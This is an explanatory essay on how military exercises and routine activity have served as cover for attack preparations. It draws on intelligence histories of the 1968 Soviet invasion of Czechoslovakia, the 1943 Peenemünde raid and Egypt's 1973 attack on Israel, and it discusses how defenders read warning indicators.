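# Military exercises and routine activity as cover for attack preparations

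## Why an exercise looks like preparation for war

In a military exercise, troops, headquarters and supply units rehearse for war, using their real equipment against an imaginary enemy or each other. Governments hold exercises to train their forces, reassure allies and deter opponents. A few have also used them as cover for an attack, meaning an innocent explanation for activity that the other side can see, rather than a way to hide it. The Soviet Union announced exercises in 1968 while it gathered the force that invaded Czechoslovakia, and Egypt disguised its preparations to attack Israel in 1973 as its usual autumn manoeuvres. In both cases, foreign intelligence services saw much of the preparation but misread its purpose.

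Military exercises are very common. In 2015 the United States and NATO ran or joined nearly 300 in Europe, and Russia held more than 4,000, presumably including many small drills, according to *Exercises and Adversaries* (Garrett, Ford and colleagues, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. Exercises that hide troop movements before a war are rare by comparison. Garrett and colleagues cite two Russian examples: Kavkaz 2008, held shortly before the invasion of Georgia, and an exercise of 150,000 personnel that masked the move into Crimea in 2014. Anyone who sees tanks on a railway and guesses that they are going to an exercise will therefore nearly always be right, but mainly because attacks are rare. The sight of the tanks adds little evidence, since tanks going to war travel by rail too.

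### What a large ground attack requires

Most armies can't launch a large-scale attack without preparing first. The best-documented case is the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that faced NATO in Europe during the Cold War, because US intelligence spent decades working out what the Pact would have to do before invading and has since declassified much of that work. A 1989 update to the CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984) put the best Soviet divisions in Central Europe at 80 to 85 per cent of their wartime strength. Support units, such as those that haul fuel or treat the wounded, stood at 15 to 30 per cent, and many existed only in plans. Many of the people needed for an invasion were therefore civilians working at their usual jobs until they were called up.

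*Mobilization* means closing that gap by calling up reservists, moving units and issuing supplies until forces are ready for war. Soviet forces had four levels of readiness, the lowest being normal peacetime routine. At the second level, soldiers returned from leave, took equipment out of storage and opened a partly staffed command post in the field. At the third, units left their barracks for dispersal areas, and commanders took control from the field posts. At the highest level, most of the reservists arrived, along with any extra equipment the units needed, but the reservists still had to train. The CIA estimated that an attack using only the forces already in Central Europe would have taken two to three weeks to prepare and required more than a million reservists. The weaker divisions in the western Soviet Union needed about five days to mobilize, but about thirty before they could attack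 at all and forty-five before they could sustain an offensive.

Much of this also happens in a large exercise. The table sets the main steps side by side.

| Step | In a large attack | In a large exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve call-up | Hundreds of thousands of people, to fill units to wartime strength | Usually few; staffs simulate the rest on paper |
| Rail and road movement | Tanks, guns and supplies to the border | The same, if the training area is near the border |
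| Field headquarters | Commanders and radio networks out of barracks | The same; often the main point of the exercise |
| Fuel | Stocks for days of advance, and trucks to carry them forward | Enough for the manoeuvre |
| Ammunition | Full combat loads, with reserves close behind | Blanks and some live rounds |
| Medical support | Hospitals, staff and blood for thousands of wounded | A few field hospitals, lightly supplied |
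| Bridging | Engineers and bridges at every river on the route | The same equipment, if troops practise a crossing |
| Air defence | Missiles and guns on alert around the assembled force | The same units, deployed for practice |

Every step in the left column has some counterpart in the right. The differences are mostly in quantity, which is hard to judge from outside. A satellite can photograph a row of ammunition trucks, but the image doesn't show whether the crates hold blanks.

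Exercises differ most from war preparations in their use of reservists. In 1984 the CIA noted that Pact exercises rarely called up many reservists, commonly simulated mass mobilization, and tended to put only one or two regiments of a division into the field. But an army that relies on reservists has to practise calling them up now and then, so even a large call-up, the most warlike step in the table, can have an innocent explanation. NBR's *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness* describes the US Army's Mobilization Exercise 76, which lasted 31 days and involved 590 reserve units. Its stated aim was to test newly revised mobilization plans.

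Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst, writes in *Strategic Warning* that large deployments and the build-up of supplies often begin weeks or months before an attack and are almost impossible to hide completely. The last steps are staff conferences, inspections, the issue of ammunition and the final orders, and outsiders can see little of these. An exercise therefore gives the attacker an explanation for the preparations that are hardest to hide. Once the troops and supplies are in place, the attacker can do much of the rest quietly. When US intelligence detected some of North Korea's final preparations in June 1950, analysts took them for "exercises", largely because they did not expect an invasion.

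### Cover, camouflage and bluff

Camouflage keeps an observer from seeing a tank regiment, while cover lets the observer see it but supplies an innocent reason for its presence. Large preparations need cover because camouflage cannot hide something like the mobilization of a million reservists. The CIA's 1984 list of likely Soviet deception methods had separate entries for camouflage materials, dummy equipment, movement in darkness and the use of exercises. Beside the entry on exercises, the analysts noted that the Soviets considered this the most feasible way to explain extensive military activity.

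Concealment also gives away more than cover when the activity is detected. Someone who finds a hidden tank regiment learns that the tanks are there and that their owner did not want anyone to know, whereas someone who counts the tanks in an announced exercise learns only the number. Cover is therefore safer for activity that the other side will probably detect anyway.

A bluff is a display of force meant to extract a concession. A leader who is bluffing wants the other side to notice the troops and be afraid, while a leader using an exercise as cover for an attack wants it to notice them and stay calm. The CIA expected that in a crisis the Warsaw Pact might deliberately leave some of its preparations in the open to show resolve and intimidate Western governments. A bluff and preparations for a real attack look the same from the air because they involve the same troops, and either leader would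 say the troops were only training.

One exercise can give soldiers training they need, put pressure on a neighbour and move an invasion force into position at the same time. The leaders may not have decided which of these purposes it will serve. According to the CIA, even an order to the highest level of readiness would not have proved that Moscow had decided on war, and a decision to prepare would probably have left the date open and the leadership free to stop. Grabo describes leaders who regard force as a last resort and hope that the threat of it will be enough; they may keep a fully assembled invasion force in place for weeks while they see whether the threat works. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978) concedes that the activity prompting a first warning would probably also be consistent with a plan to defend, to bargain harder or to act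 in some other region.

This limits what better spying can achieve. An agent in the right office might truthfully report that leaders have not decided to attack, but that report could be out of date a week later, with no new troop movement to signal the change.

### What an exercise conceals

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception and the author of *Stratagem* (1969), distinguished five things that an attacker can hide or mislead about. Davis and Grabo, in *Deception*, a 1972 talk to US military planners, set them out as follows:

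- *intention*: whether an attack is coming at all
- *time*: when it will come
- *place*: where it will fall
- *strength*: how large the attacking force is
- *style*: what form the operation will take, or what weapons it will use

An exercise is poor at hiding the place, strength and style of an attack. It gathers troops near where they will fight, which helps observers narrow down the place. Observers can also count the units, although an army can announce fewer troops than it sends. If the troops rehearse a river crossing, the other side has reason to expect one in the attack.

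An exercise hides intention well because it offers another explanation for everything observers see. Davis and Grabo considered intention by far the most important of the five for a defender. They judged that the greatest warning failures were those in which intelligence services or leaders did not see that an attack was coming at all, and so had done nothing to prevent it or limit the damage.

An exercise is useful to an attacker because it can hide the timing of an attack as well as the intention. It provides a reason to keep troops ready for days or weeks, and the attack can begin on any of those days. Grabo observes that timing is probably the easiest part of a plan to change, since the order only has to go out a few hours ahead once the troops are in position. The timing can stay secret even after the defender has recognized the intention. The Japanese watched Soviet forces build up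 in the Far East for about seven months before August 1945. They correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria and that it would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack on the night of 8 August still came without immediate warning.

### How a defender reads the signs

Intelligence services look for *indicators*, which are observable steps that an army is more likely to take when it is preparing an attack than when it is not. An indicator's value depends on the ratio between those two likelihoods. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty military trains reach the border in 95 per cent of months in which an army is preparing to attack and in 1 per cent of other months. The ratio is 95, and the trains are strong evidence of preparations. If the army also holds a large exercise every September, so that the trains arrive in 90 per cent of peaceful Septembers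 too, the ratio for that month falls to about 1.06 and the trains are almost no evidence.

The figure for peaceful months comes from the *baseline*, the level and pattern of activity that a defender regards as normal. In 1978 the CIA attributed its ability to detect preparations for war to its close watch on ordinary civilian and military life in the Pact countries. Soviet training made this easier because it ran in two six-month cycles, separated by the departure of one set of conscripts and the arrival of the next, so analysts knew roughly what to expect in a given month. But a baseline includes whatever an army does regularly, so if the army often assembles an invasion-sized force for practice, the defender will regard that as normal too.

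A *false alarm* is a warning that is not followed by an attack, even if the warning was accurate when given. In the winter of 1939–40 Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, secretly told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them. The dates were real, but Hitler kept postponing, so anyone in The Hague tracking the reports would have counted each one as a false alarm.

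*Warning time* is the interval between a usable warning and the attack. A warning that arrives three hours ahead may be usable for a commander in the field, but it gives a government little chance to decide anything. The CIA separated "warning of war", a judgment that a state is preparing for war and that the risk has risen, from "warning of attack", a judgment that it also means to strike soon. It expected to provide the first much more reliably. In 1989 it thought it could give four to five weeks' notice of the largest kind of Warsaw Pact attack. That notice begins only when analysts recognise the preparations for what they are, so if they mistake the first two weeks for an exercise, they lose two weeks of warning. DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, thought that a Soviet build-up lasting about a month would proceed in phases, possibly under cover of an exercise.

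### Routine activity without an exercise: Peenemünde, 1943

Any activity that has become routine can serve as cover. On the night of 17 August 1943, the British sent 596 heavy bombers against Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. They also sent eight fast, light Mosquito bombers to Berlin.

Mosquito raids on Berlin were not new. A Bomber Command diary lists seven Mosquitoes going there five nights earlier, under *Minor Operations*, while more than 650 heavy bombers attacked Milan and Turin. Mosquitoes returned on the night of 15 August, when a London dispatch, in Papers Past's *Milan Again*, reported that they had bombed Berlin "again". Peenemünde lies north of Berlin, and bombers bound for either could approach over the Baltic.

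According to *Peenemünde*, the diary's entry for the night of the raid, the eight Mosquitoes drew off most of the German night fighters during the first two of the attack's three phases. The fighters then arrived in force and caught the last wave. The 40 heavy bombers lost included 17 of one group's 109 aircraft and 12 of another's 57. One Mosquito was lost over Berlin.

In this case, the attackers concealed where they would strike. Germany had been under air attack for years and had no doubt about British intentions. Routine did not stop the defenders from responding to what they saw, but their fighters flew to the wrong city. The diary attributes this to the diversion that night. The earlier raids had at least made Berlin a believable destination, though how much they contributed can only be inferred.

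## Learning to believe announcements: Czechoslovakia, 1968

For years before 1968, the Soviet Union accurately announced its large exercises in Eastern Europe. Western analysts who checked an announcement found troops training at the stated time and place. This was a form of *conditioning*, which means teaching an observer, on purpose or by accident, to expect that a certain activity is harmless. The familiar event was a public statement rather than an air raid, as it had been at Peenemünde, and each accurate statement made the next one easier to believe, whether or not it was true.

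Davis and Grabo told military planners in 1972 that a government has to be credible before it can deceive anyone, so it can't lie all the time. They thought Soviet denials about missiles in Cuba in 1962 could have some credibility only because Moscow rarely told an American president an outright lie.

The Czechoslovak crisis began in January 1968, when Alexander Dubček became head of the country's Communist Party. He set out to widen freedom of speech and hold real elections, and there was talk of legalizing other parties. This period became known as the Prague Spring. Soviet leaders feared that the reforms would spread. They also had a military worry, because in a war with NATO the Czechoslovak army was to lead the Warsaw Pact's attack into southern Germany. Dubček kept promising to stay in the alliance. He and his colleagues feared a repeat of 1956, when Soviet troops had crushed an uprising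 in Hungary.

### How an exercise brought Soviet troops into the country

Soviet troops gathered along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the second half of March, according to Donald Steury's CIA history of the crisis (2009). US analysts thought this was a precaution. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, argues that from April onward Moscow was trying to get troops into Czechoslovakia one way or another, because it expected their presence to help it regain political control.

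At first, Marshal Yakubovsky, the commander of the Warsaw Pact's forces, urged Prague several times to accept a "temporary" Soviet deployment, but Prague refused, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. Between 6 and 12 May, several Soviet divisions in East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union moved up to the Czechoslovak border. On 9 May the CIA reported Soviet troops south of Kraków heading towards Czechoslovakia, and concluded that Moscow was making a show of force to slow the reforms.

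Later in May the Soviet defence minister and prime minister visited Prague, and Warsaw Pact exercises in Czechoslovakia and Poland were then announced for June. Dubček's government had refused to let Soviet troops be stationed in the country, but it agreed to host an exercise. In June the CIA (1968) reported that no Soviet combat troops would enter Czechoslovakia, only signal units to keep Czechoslovak forces in contact with the other armies. It also noted that many Czechoslovaks feared the exercise would be cover for an intervention. The Defence Ministry in Prague had issued several vague statements to calm them.

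The exercise, called Šumava, ran from 20 to 30 June, but the first foreign troops arrived on 31 May, almost three weeks before it began. It was a command-post and communications exercise, which mainly involves headquarters and radio networks and requires few combat troops to move. Grabo calls the deployment a first, silent invasion. She writes that the Soviet Union grossly misled the Czechoslovak leaders about the size and purpose of the exercise and sent in far more than the token force it had announced.

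Šumava gave Moscow command posts, communications and some combat troops inside a country that had refused a garrison. It also gave the troops a reason to leave slowly. Prague and Moscow both announced that the exercise was over, but Moscow then retracted its announcement. A CIA memorandum from mid-July, included in CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, describes Prague as negotiating the removal of the foreign troops. The Czechoslovak defence minister claimed that 35 per cent of them had left, but Soviet ground troops, aircraft and tanks remained. The Warsaw Pact's commander had reportedly already proposed another exercise in Czechoslovakia for August.

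At the end of July, Western military attachés found at least one full Soviet division still in Czechoslovakia, equipped for combat. The last troops left by about 3 August, but many stopped just across the border. Western observers noticed that they had left behind the signs directing convoys along the military routes into the country, which a returning column would need.

### How the rear-services exercise completed the force

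The troops that Moscow had moved in May and June were poorly equipped for an invasion, as CIA analysts explained in a memorandum of 2 August. Soviet divisions, and to a large extent the armies above them, had only combat tasks. They depended for most of their supplies on a larger command called a front, whose transport, depots and repair units made up its rear services. Outside East Germany, Soviet fronts hardly existed in peacetime, and their service units were small staffs that looked after troops in barracks. A division could travel a long way without this support but could fight for only a few days. The analysts had therefore seen the May and June movements mainly as a show of force.

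On 23 July Moscow announced a second exercise, Niemen, for rear services across the whole western Soviet Union. It would last until 10 August and involve calling up reservists, requisitioning lorries from civilian employers and taking equipment out of storage. On 30 July Moscow extended the exercise to East Germany and Poland and included their forces. Moscow did not hide this mobilization, which stretched from Latvia to Ukraine, but gave a false reason for it.

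The CIA memorandum describes a rapid buildup. The railways reportedly began massing Polish wagons around the time of the announcement, and from about 28 July Soviet units entered Poland from the Baltic and Belorussian districts. By 30 July five armies stood near the Czechoslovak border, and the tactical air forces nearby had grown by 70 per cent. The analysts called the mobilization of reservists and vehicles unprecedented for the Soviet Union in peacetime, and thought it might already be enough to support twice the usual number of Soviet ground troops in Eastern Europe. They saw no sign that Moscow was also bringing its weakest divisions up to strength, which a war with NATO would have required.

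Two more exercises followed as Niemen reached its closing date. On 10 August the Warsaw Pact announced a communications exercise, according to Cryptologic Almanac's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, a history by the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Grabo adds that the exercise covered the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, and that senior commanders were meeting in Poland and East Germany. An air-defence exercise, Skyshield, ran over much of the western Soviet Union from 11 to 20 August. Their military value is easier to infer than to document. The communications exercise would explain why commanders were in the field and their radio networks were busy, and Skyshield would explain why crews were on alert behind the assembled armies. Neither kind of exercise was unusual in itself. The CIA (1981) lists air defence and rear services among the regular entries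 in the Pact's joint exercise plan.

From 23 July to 20 August, there was nearly always an exercise to account for the troops. This mattered most in August, when the political crisis seemed to be over. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at Čierna nad Tisou from 29 July, and on 3 August a larger meeting at Bratislava ended with a bland declaration of unity. The Soviet press stopped attacking Prague. Between 7 and 9 August most of the Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, left for holidays near the Black Sea, but the troops did not go home.

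The CIA history dates the decision to invade to an emergency Politburo meeting on 18 August. The timeline in the agency's *Lessons Learned* puts that meeting on 19 August, and Grabo puts the final decision at 16 or 17 August. Soviet forces across Central Europe then imposed a radio blackout. Late in the evening of 20 August, the last day of Skyshield, Soviet special forces seized Prague airport. By the next morning some 20 divisions, about 250,000 men, were entering Czechoslovakia from three sides.

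### Whether the exercises took place

In their 1972 talk, Davis and Grabo said that many US analysts had accepted the Soviet announcements more or less at face value and had written in daily reports and briefings that the troops were on exercise. The speakers blamed this largely on a long run of announcements that had all proved accurate in the analysts' experience. Even after the invasion, some official reviews still described what the troops had supposedly practised, using details that came entirely from the Soviet press. Davis and Grabo referred to "these so-called exercises" and complained that people wrote about them as if they had really occurred.

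Steury's history for the CIA nevertheless lists Šumava, Niemen and Skyshield by name and date, though it adds that Moscow designed them to mask the build-up. In her handbook, Grabo denies only that any genuine exercises took place in July and August. Her chronology includes Šumava, in June, as an exercise that the Pact conducted, so only Niemen and Skyshield remain in dispute.

The history is weak evidence that those two exercises were genuine, since it shows only that their names and dates went into the record. Its closing date for Niemen is the one Moscow announced. Its footnotes for Šumava and the rear-services exercise lead back to a 1970 article by Grabo, *Soviet Deception in the Czechoslovak Crisis*, so it is hardly an independent check on her.

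Much of what Moscow announced did happen. Reservists reported for duty, civilian lorries went to the army, and units assembled in the areas named, but the stated purpose was false. An analyst who checked Niemen as earlier exercises had been checked, by looking for activity at the stated time and place, would have found it and might have felt reassured. The earlier announcements had been accurate about times and places, but analysts could not tell from them whether Moscow would be truthful about its purpose when it was preparing to use force.

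Anyone considering that question could have looked at how Moscow behaved before using force, instead of how it announced exercises. Grabo recalls that on the eve of the attack that crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, Soviet officers opened talks with the Hungarians about withdrawing Soviet troops. The case in Cuba was also relevant evidence. Conditioning may have done harm here by making the exercise notices seem like the natural record to consult.

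### How much of the surprise the exercises explain

The exercises did not hide the invasion force from the CIA. On 2 August, eighteen days before the attack, the agency reported that the Soviet high command had completed enough preparations to intervene "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership". Its analysts had stopped taking Šumava at face value even earlier. In the mid-July memorandum, they put "exercises" in quotation marks, called them a pretext, and judged that the Soviet Union had in a real sense already intervened under the cover of the Warsaw Pact.

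This evidence narrows Davis and Grabo's argument but doesn't refute it. Some offices may have repeated the Soviet explanation while others saw through it. But Davis and Grabo named no analysts or reports, and their talk was partly a plea for better training in deception, which the example supported. Davis directed the National Indications Center, the small interagency staff that worked on warning, and Grabo worked for him. They also called the Soviet deception in 1968 elementary, because Moscow openly wanted to restore orthodox Communist control in Prague.

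Beliefs about Soviet policy probably explain more of the surprise. Grabo's handbook quotes a post-invasion study of how US analysts had divided by mid-July. One group thought that the Soviet Union had matured since 1956 and would not risk its improving relations with the United States, or its standing with Western Communist parties, by invading an ally. These analysts considered an invasion irrational and tended to see each new troop movement as more pressure on Dubček. The other group thought that Moscow could not tolerate losing Czechoslovakia and would use any means to keep it, so they tended to see the same movements as preparations for an invasion.

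Analysts were already divided before Moscow announced Niemen, so Niemen can't have caused the split. The first group could dismiss the official explanation as a lie and still decide that the troops were there to frighten Prague rather than to invade. Steury writes that most US analysts still expected restraint even after the CIA had warned that the exercises might be signs of an intervention.

On the day of the invasion, President Johnson discounted a warning for diplomatic reasons unrelated to military exercises. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told him that the Politburo had met in an emergency session and that this probably meant an invasion. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." Unlike Helms, Johnson knew that the American and Soviet governments were due to announce talks on limiting nuclear arms the next day. His explanation was reasonable, and it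 fitted the belief that Moscow now cared most about good relations with Washington.

It is harder to say how much Moscow's own hesitation contributed. On 21 August CIA analysts wrote that the decision to invade had probably come late. They cited the holidays, the quiet press and the failure to quickly produce a replacement government in Prague, since a long-settled plan would presumably have had one ready. If they were right, there was no final decision in early August for any source to report.

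Grabo doesn't think this excuses the analysts. She counts five occasions between April and August when the Soviet leaders must have made a decision, and considers the Warsaw meeting of 14 and 15 July the crucial one. She believes the Soviet Union and its four partners agreed there to prepare a full invasion and to carry it out unless a last political effort worked, leaving only the final order for August. Her evidence includes the size of the build-up and a reliable report by the end of July that Moscow had decided to break Czechoslovak resistance by force if necessary. She grants that the evidence isn't conclusive, but criticizes her colleagues for saying only that Moscow was keeping its options open, without asking which options it had left.

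A conditional decision in July would fit most of the evidence both sides cite and explain why the leaders mobilized on such a scale and then went on holiday. In a later study, the CIA (1970) took a similar view of Soviet conduct, describing the leadership as "fallible in its tactics but certain in its objectives". Waiting may also have made an invasion more likely. The analysts of 21 August suggested that the cost of keeping so many troops mobilized put pressure on the leadership to use them or send them home.

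On this reading, the exercises were most useful to Moscow in August. They gave it a public reason to keep an invasion force in place for more than two weeks after Bratislava, while it waited to see whether Dubček would give way. Fear of an intervention declined in Washington during those weeks, though the talks and the friendlier press would have had that effect without any exercise. The evidence isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the exercises.

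The NSA history offers another explanation, concluding that no warning report appeared because the system for producing one had not yet evolved. It cites an unnamed scholar's view that DIA would almost certainly have issued a warning by 19 August if it had possessed the system it developed later. The United States did already have a warning organization, however. Grabo traces the Watch Committee, an interagency group that issued a numbered weekly report on possible attacks, back to 1950, and the committee had had its own staff since 1954.

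There seems to have been no way to turn an alarming military picture into a formal alert when analysts disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Watch Committee's reports expressed the shared view of all the agencies, and the committee drew most of its expertise from the same analysts who wrote the daily intelligence. When those analysts were split, they settled on saying that Soviet forces were ready to invade if Moscow decided to. Grabo concedes that this was accurate, but it left readers with the impression that the important decisions were still to come.

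A formal alert on 19 August would have come only a day before the attack. The failure lay mostly in how officials used the eighteen days before it. In the terms the CIA later used, the United States had warning of war by 2 August but lacked warning of attack. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room were both convinced that an invasion was imminent, but neither could say when. A US satellite had taken photographs that might have helped, showing packed airfields and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but the film came back to earth only after the invasion.

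## Learning to discount alarms: Egypt and Israel, 1973

A defender can also grow tolerant of threatening activity after taking it seriously. If the government calls up reservists and no attack comes, the people who opposed the alarm have a record of being right the next time. This happened in Israel in the spring of 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and Egypt used its usual autumn exercise as cover.

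Israel had taken the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in June 1967. Since then the Egyptian and Israeli armies had faced each other across the Suez Canal. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the intelligence failure, counts 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts along the canal on the day of the attack, with 290 tanks behind them, against five Egyptian infantry divisions with 1,300 tanks. Reservists made up 80 per cent of the Israeli army, so the country's defence depended on calling them up in time. Military intelligence was supposed to give at least two days' warning, and in 1972 it had promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely.

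### The exercises and the spring alert

From 1968 the Egyptian army held manoeuvres each spring and autumn under the name Tahrir, or "Liberation", according to Tal Tovy's chapter *From Maneuvers to War* in *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army volume on deception. The total number is unclear. Two a year would make the exercise of October 1973 about the twelfth, but it was called Tahrir 41. Smaller exercises may account for the difference, or the number may not be a running count. Tovy doesn't say how many exercises included a reserve call-up.

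In December 1972, and more often in April and May 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to go to war. Egypt was massing troops, artillery and bridging equipment on its side of the Suez Canal. One warning came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In April he sent the agency the code word for imminent war, then told its director, Zvi Zamir, that Egypt would attack in mid-May.

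Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, disagreed. His directorate told the cabinet that the probability of an attack was very low. The army went on alert anyway, under the code name Blue-White. Tovy writes that it began mobilizing its reserves, while Brookings describes a limited call-up and a few units sent forward. The army also set up a new armoured division, moved emergency stores closer to the front and reviewed its plan for fighting on two fronts. The expected date then passed without an attack.

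Neither account gives the cost of the alert. The new division and the forward stores presumably kept some of their value, but the people who had raised the alarm lost credibility. Zeira, who had opposed them, gained standing in the army.

He had been right about May, but that was only weak evidence for his reasons, because May would have been just as quiet whether Egypt had been bluffing or had postponed a real attack. Tovy considers it unclear whether Egypt meant to fight that spring. Documents that Egypt's defence ministry released in 2024 do not settle the question. Al Majalla, an Arab news magazine, reports that the chief of operations, Abdul Ghani el-Gamasy, asked his senior officers at the start of 1973 to suggest dates for an attack. Hosni Mubarak, then the air force commander, proposed several moonlit periods, the earliest in mid-February and the latest in mid-December, so Egyptian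 planners were considering dates both before and after the May alarm.

When the Egyptian exercise ended in May, part of the spring build-up stayed near the canal, including many of the artillery units, much of the bridging equipment and the anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt therefore had less to bring forward in the autumn, which left less movement for Israel to notice.

### What Israel thought Egypt would need

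Zeira's estimate depended on what Israelis called "the Concept", the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Much of the first part came from Marwan, who had supplied secret papers, including minutes of Egyptian talks with Soviet leaders. These indicated that Sadat wanted long-range aircraft to attack Israeli airfields, and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv so that Israel would hesitate to bomb Cairo. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have such forces ready before 1975 or 1976.

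This was a reasonable view of a war to retake all of Sinai, in which Egyptian troops would have had to cross a desert under Israeli air attack. But in late 1972 Sadat settled on a smaller aim, which was to cross the canal along its whole length and hold a strip eight to twelve kilometres deep on the far side. Abouseada, a brigadier in the Egyptian army, explains in *The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6 1973* (2000) that Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic stalemate and negotiate from a better position, and that the first advance would go no further than the anti-aircraft missiles could protect it. Because the army would stay within range of that protection, it could do without the bombers.

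The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) treats the failure to notice this change as at least as serious as missing the date, and blames Israel's generals as much as its intelligence officers. Even by the old standard, Egypt had begun to meet one of the conditions. The Soviet Union delivered a brigade of Scuds in August 1973 and Egyptian crews started training on them immediately, but Israeli military intelligence did not change its estimate.

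### How Egypt encouraged the belief

The Magruder principle in military deception holds that it is easier to reinforce an opponent's existing belief than to persuade him of a new one. Egypt applied it with some care. Sadat ordered a study of how Israelis thought about their security, and his staff found much of what they needed in press interviews. Israel had an election due in October 1973, so its politicians and generals were talking freely about the prospects of war.

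The planners then supplied evidence for what those leaders already thought. They put out stories about badly maintained equipment and the lasting harm from Sadat's expulsion of Soviet military advisers in 1972, and spread rumours of a quarrel between Egypt and Syria. The Egyptian press also argued for using Arab oil to make the United States pressure Israel, which suggested that Egypt had turned from war to diplomacy.

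*Strategic deception in the October War* (Mansour, 2023) dates the deception plan to May 1971, when Sadat asked Ahmed Ismail, his new intelligence chief, to draw one up. Senior officers discussed a first version in July 1972, and the government began to carry it out that October, when Ismail became minister of war. Mansour, a researcher at an Egyptian institute, lists many signs of ordinary life that the government arranged for the last weeks before the attack. Several ministers went abroad, officials announced that the war minister's wife was having urgent surgery in London, and the foreign ministry announced that Princess Margaret, the British queen's sister, would visit on 7 October.

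These steps are easier to document than their effect. Zeira did cite a speech that Sadat gave on 27 September as a sign that war was not close, and Israeli leaders had said publicly that the loss of the Soviet advisers weakened Egypt. Neither Tovy nor Brookings reports any Israeli official mentioning the princess or the surgery. Mansour also counts the advisers' expulsion among the deceptions, but Tovy writes that it left the army in poor condition for some months, so it looks more like a genuine decision that Egypt later found useful.

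Israel also knew the scenario of the autumn exercise, which included crossing the canal and conquering all of Sinai within seven days. The Egyptian army clearly could not do that, so the activity looked more like an exercise. To bring bridging equipment forward, the army sent large convoys to the canal over several weeks and then drove them back west, leaving some of the equipment hidden near the bank. Commanders used open channels, which Israel could intercept, to invite soldiers to sign up for the pilgrimage to Mecca. Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers fishing and swimming.

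Most of those soldiers were not acting, because very few people knew that a war was coming. Israel later questioned 4,000 prisoners and found that 95 per cent had learned of it only on the morning of the attack. Four of 18 captured colonels had known by 4 October. Sadat kept the plan from his own foreign minister, who was discussing peace with the Americans. In a letter released in 2024, the director of Egypt's Nasser Military Academy urged the command to restrict information because, he claimed, Arabs were bad at keeping secrets. He added that the same habit could help to spread information quickly.

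### From the call-up to the attack

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister. He told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in, but he gave no date. Two days later Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists. On 30 September the Israeli general staff heard that Egypt was about to begin a major exercise and did not intend to go to war, and that Syria was therefore unlikely to try more than a raid or a day's fighting.

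Tahrir 41 began on 1 October, and Egyptian newspapers reported that it would end on 7 October. The army cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward to the canal. Zeira declined to bring in extra analysts and chose not to activate some highly sensitive equipment for intercepting communications.

On 3 October Meir, just back from Europe, met her defence officials. Zeira was ill, so Aryeh Shalev, his head of research, spoke for the directorate. Shalev explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise, reminded Meir that the directorate had been right in May and called the risk of war low. The exercise could not explain Syria's build-up. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 during the spring scare, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev attributed this to Syrian fears of an Israeli attack after an air battle in September. Meir thanked him for calming her. On the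 same day the Egyptian war minister was in Damascus, setting the attack for two in the afternoon of 6 October.

On 4 October, Egypt released many of the reservists and announced that the others would go home when the exercise ended. The army appeared to be standing down, but the release did little to weaken the attack because Egypt had filled its front-line units with regular soldiers. Unlike Israel, Egypt could therefore call up and dismiss reservists without changing its readiness much.

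On 5 October, Soviet transport aircraft began flying the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, because Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was near. An exercise did not explain the evacuation. Fear of an Israeli attack might have explained it, but Israel had also intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said that the Soviets were leaving because they expected Egypt and Syria to attack.

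That morning, military intelligence issued a long review listing many warning signs. In the fortieth paragraph, it acknowledged that the emergency deployment along the canal looked like preparation for an offensive, but it judged the probability of war to be low because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. By then, five of the research division's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, which the review's readers did not know.

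Late on 5 October Marwan told Zamir in London that the attack would come the next day at six in the evening. His message reached Israel between three and four in the morning on 6 October. Shortly before six Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told the army to call up some reservists but not to mobilize fully. At nine the cabinet ordered a larger call-up and ruled out striking first. Egypt and Syria attacked at two in the afternoon, about ten hours after the warning arrived and before most reserve units were ready.

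### Habituation or prior belief

*Habituation* is a weaker response to a repeated signal, whether or not the signal has become less informative. In an article for ICGS, an Israeli think tank, a former researcher in Israeli military intelligence offers habituation as part of the explanation. He writes that the "exercise routine" badly eroded the service's alertness, and suspects that Hamas deliberately reused the method in 2023. Statements by Israeli officers give the habituation explanation some support. They took Tahrir 41 to be the same as the exercises of earlier years, and on 3 October Shalev argued from the fact that May had passed without an attack.

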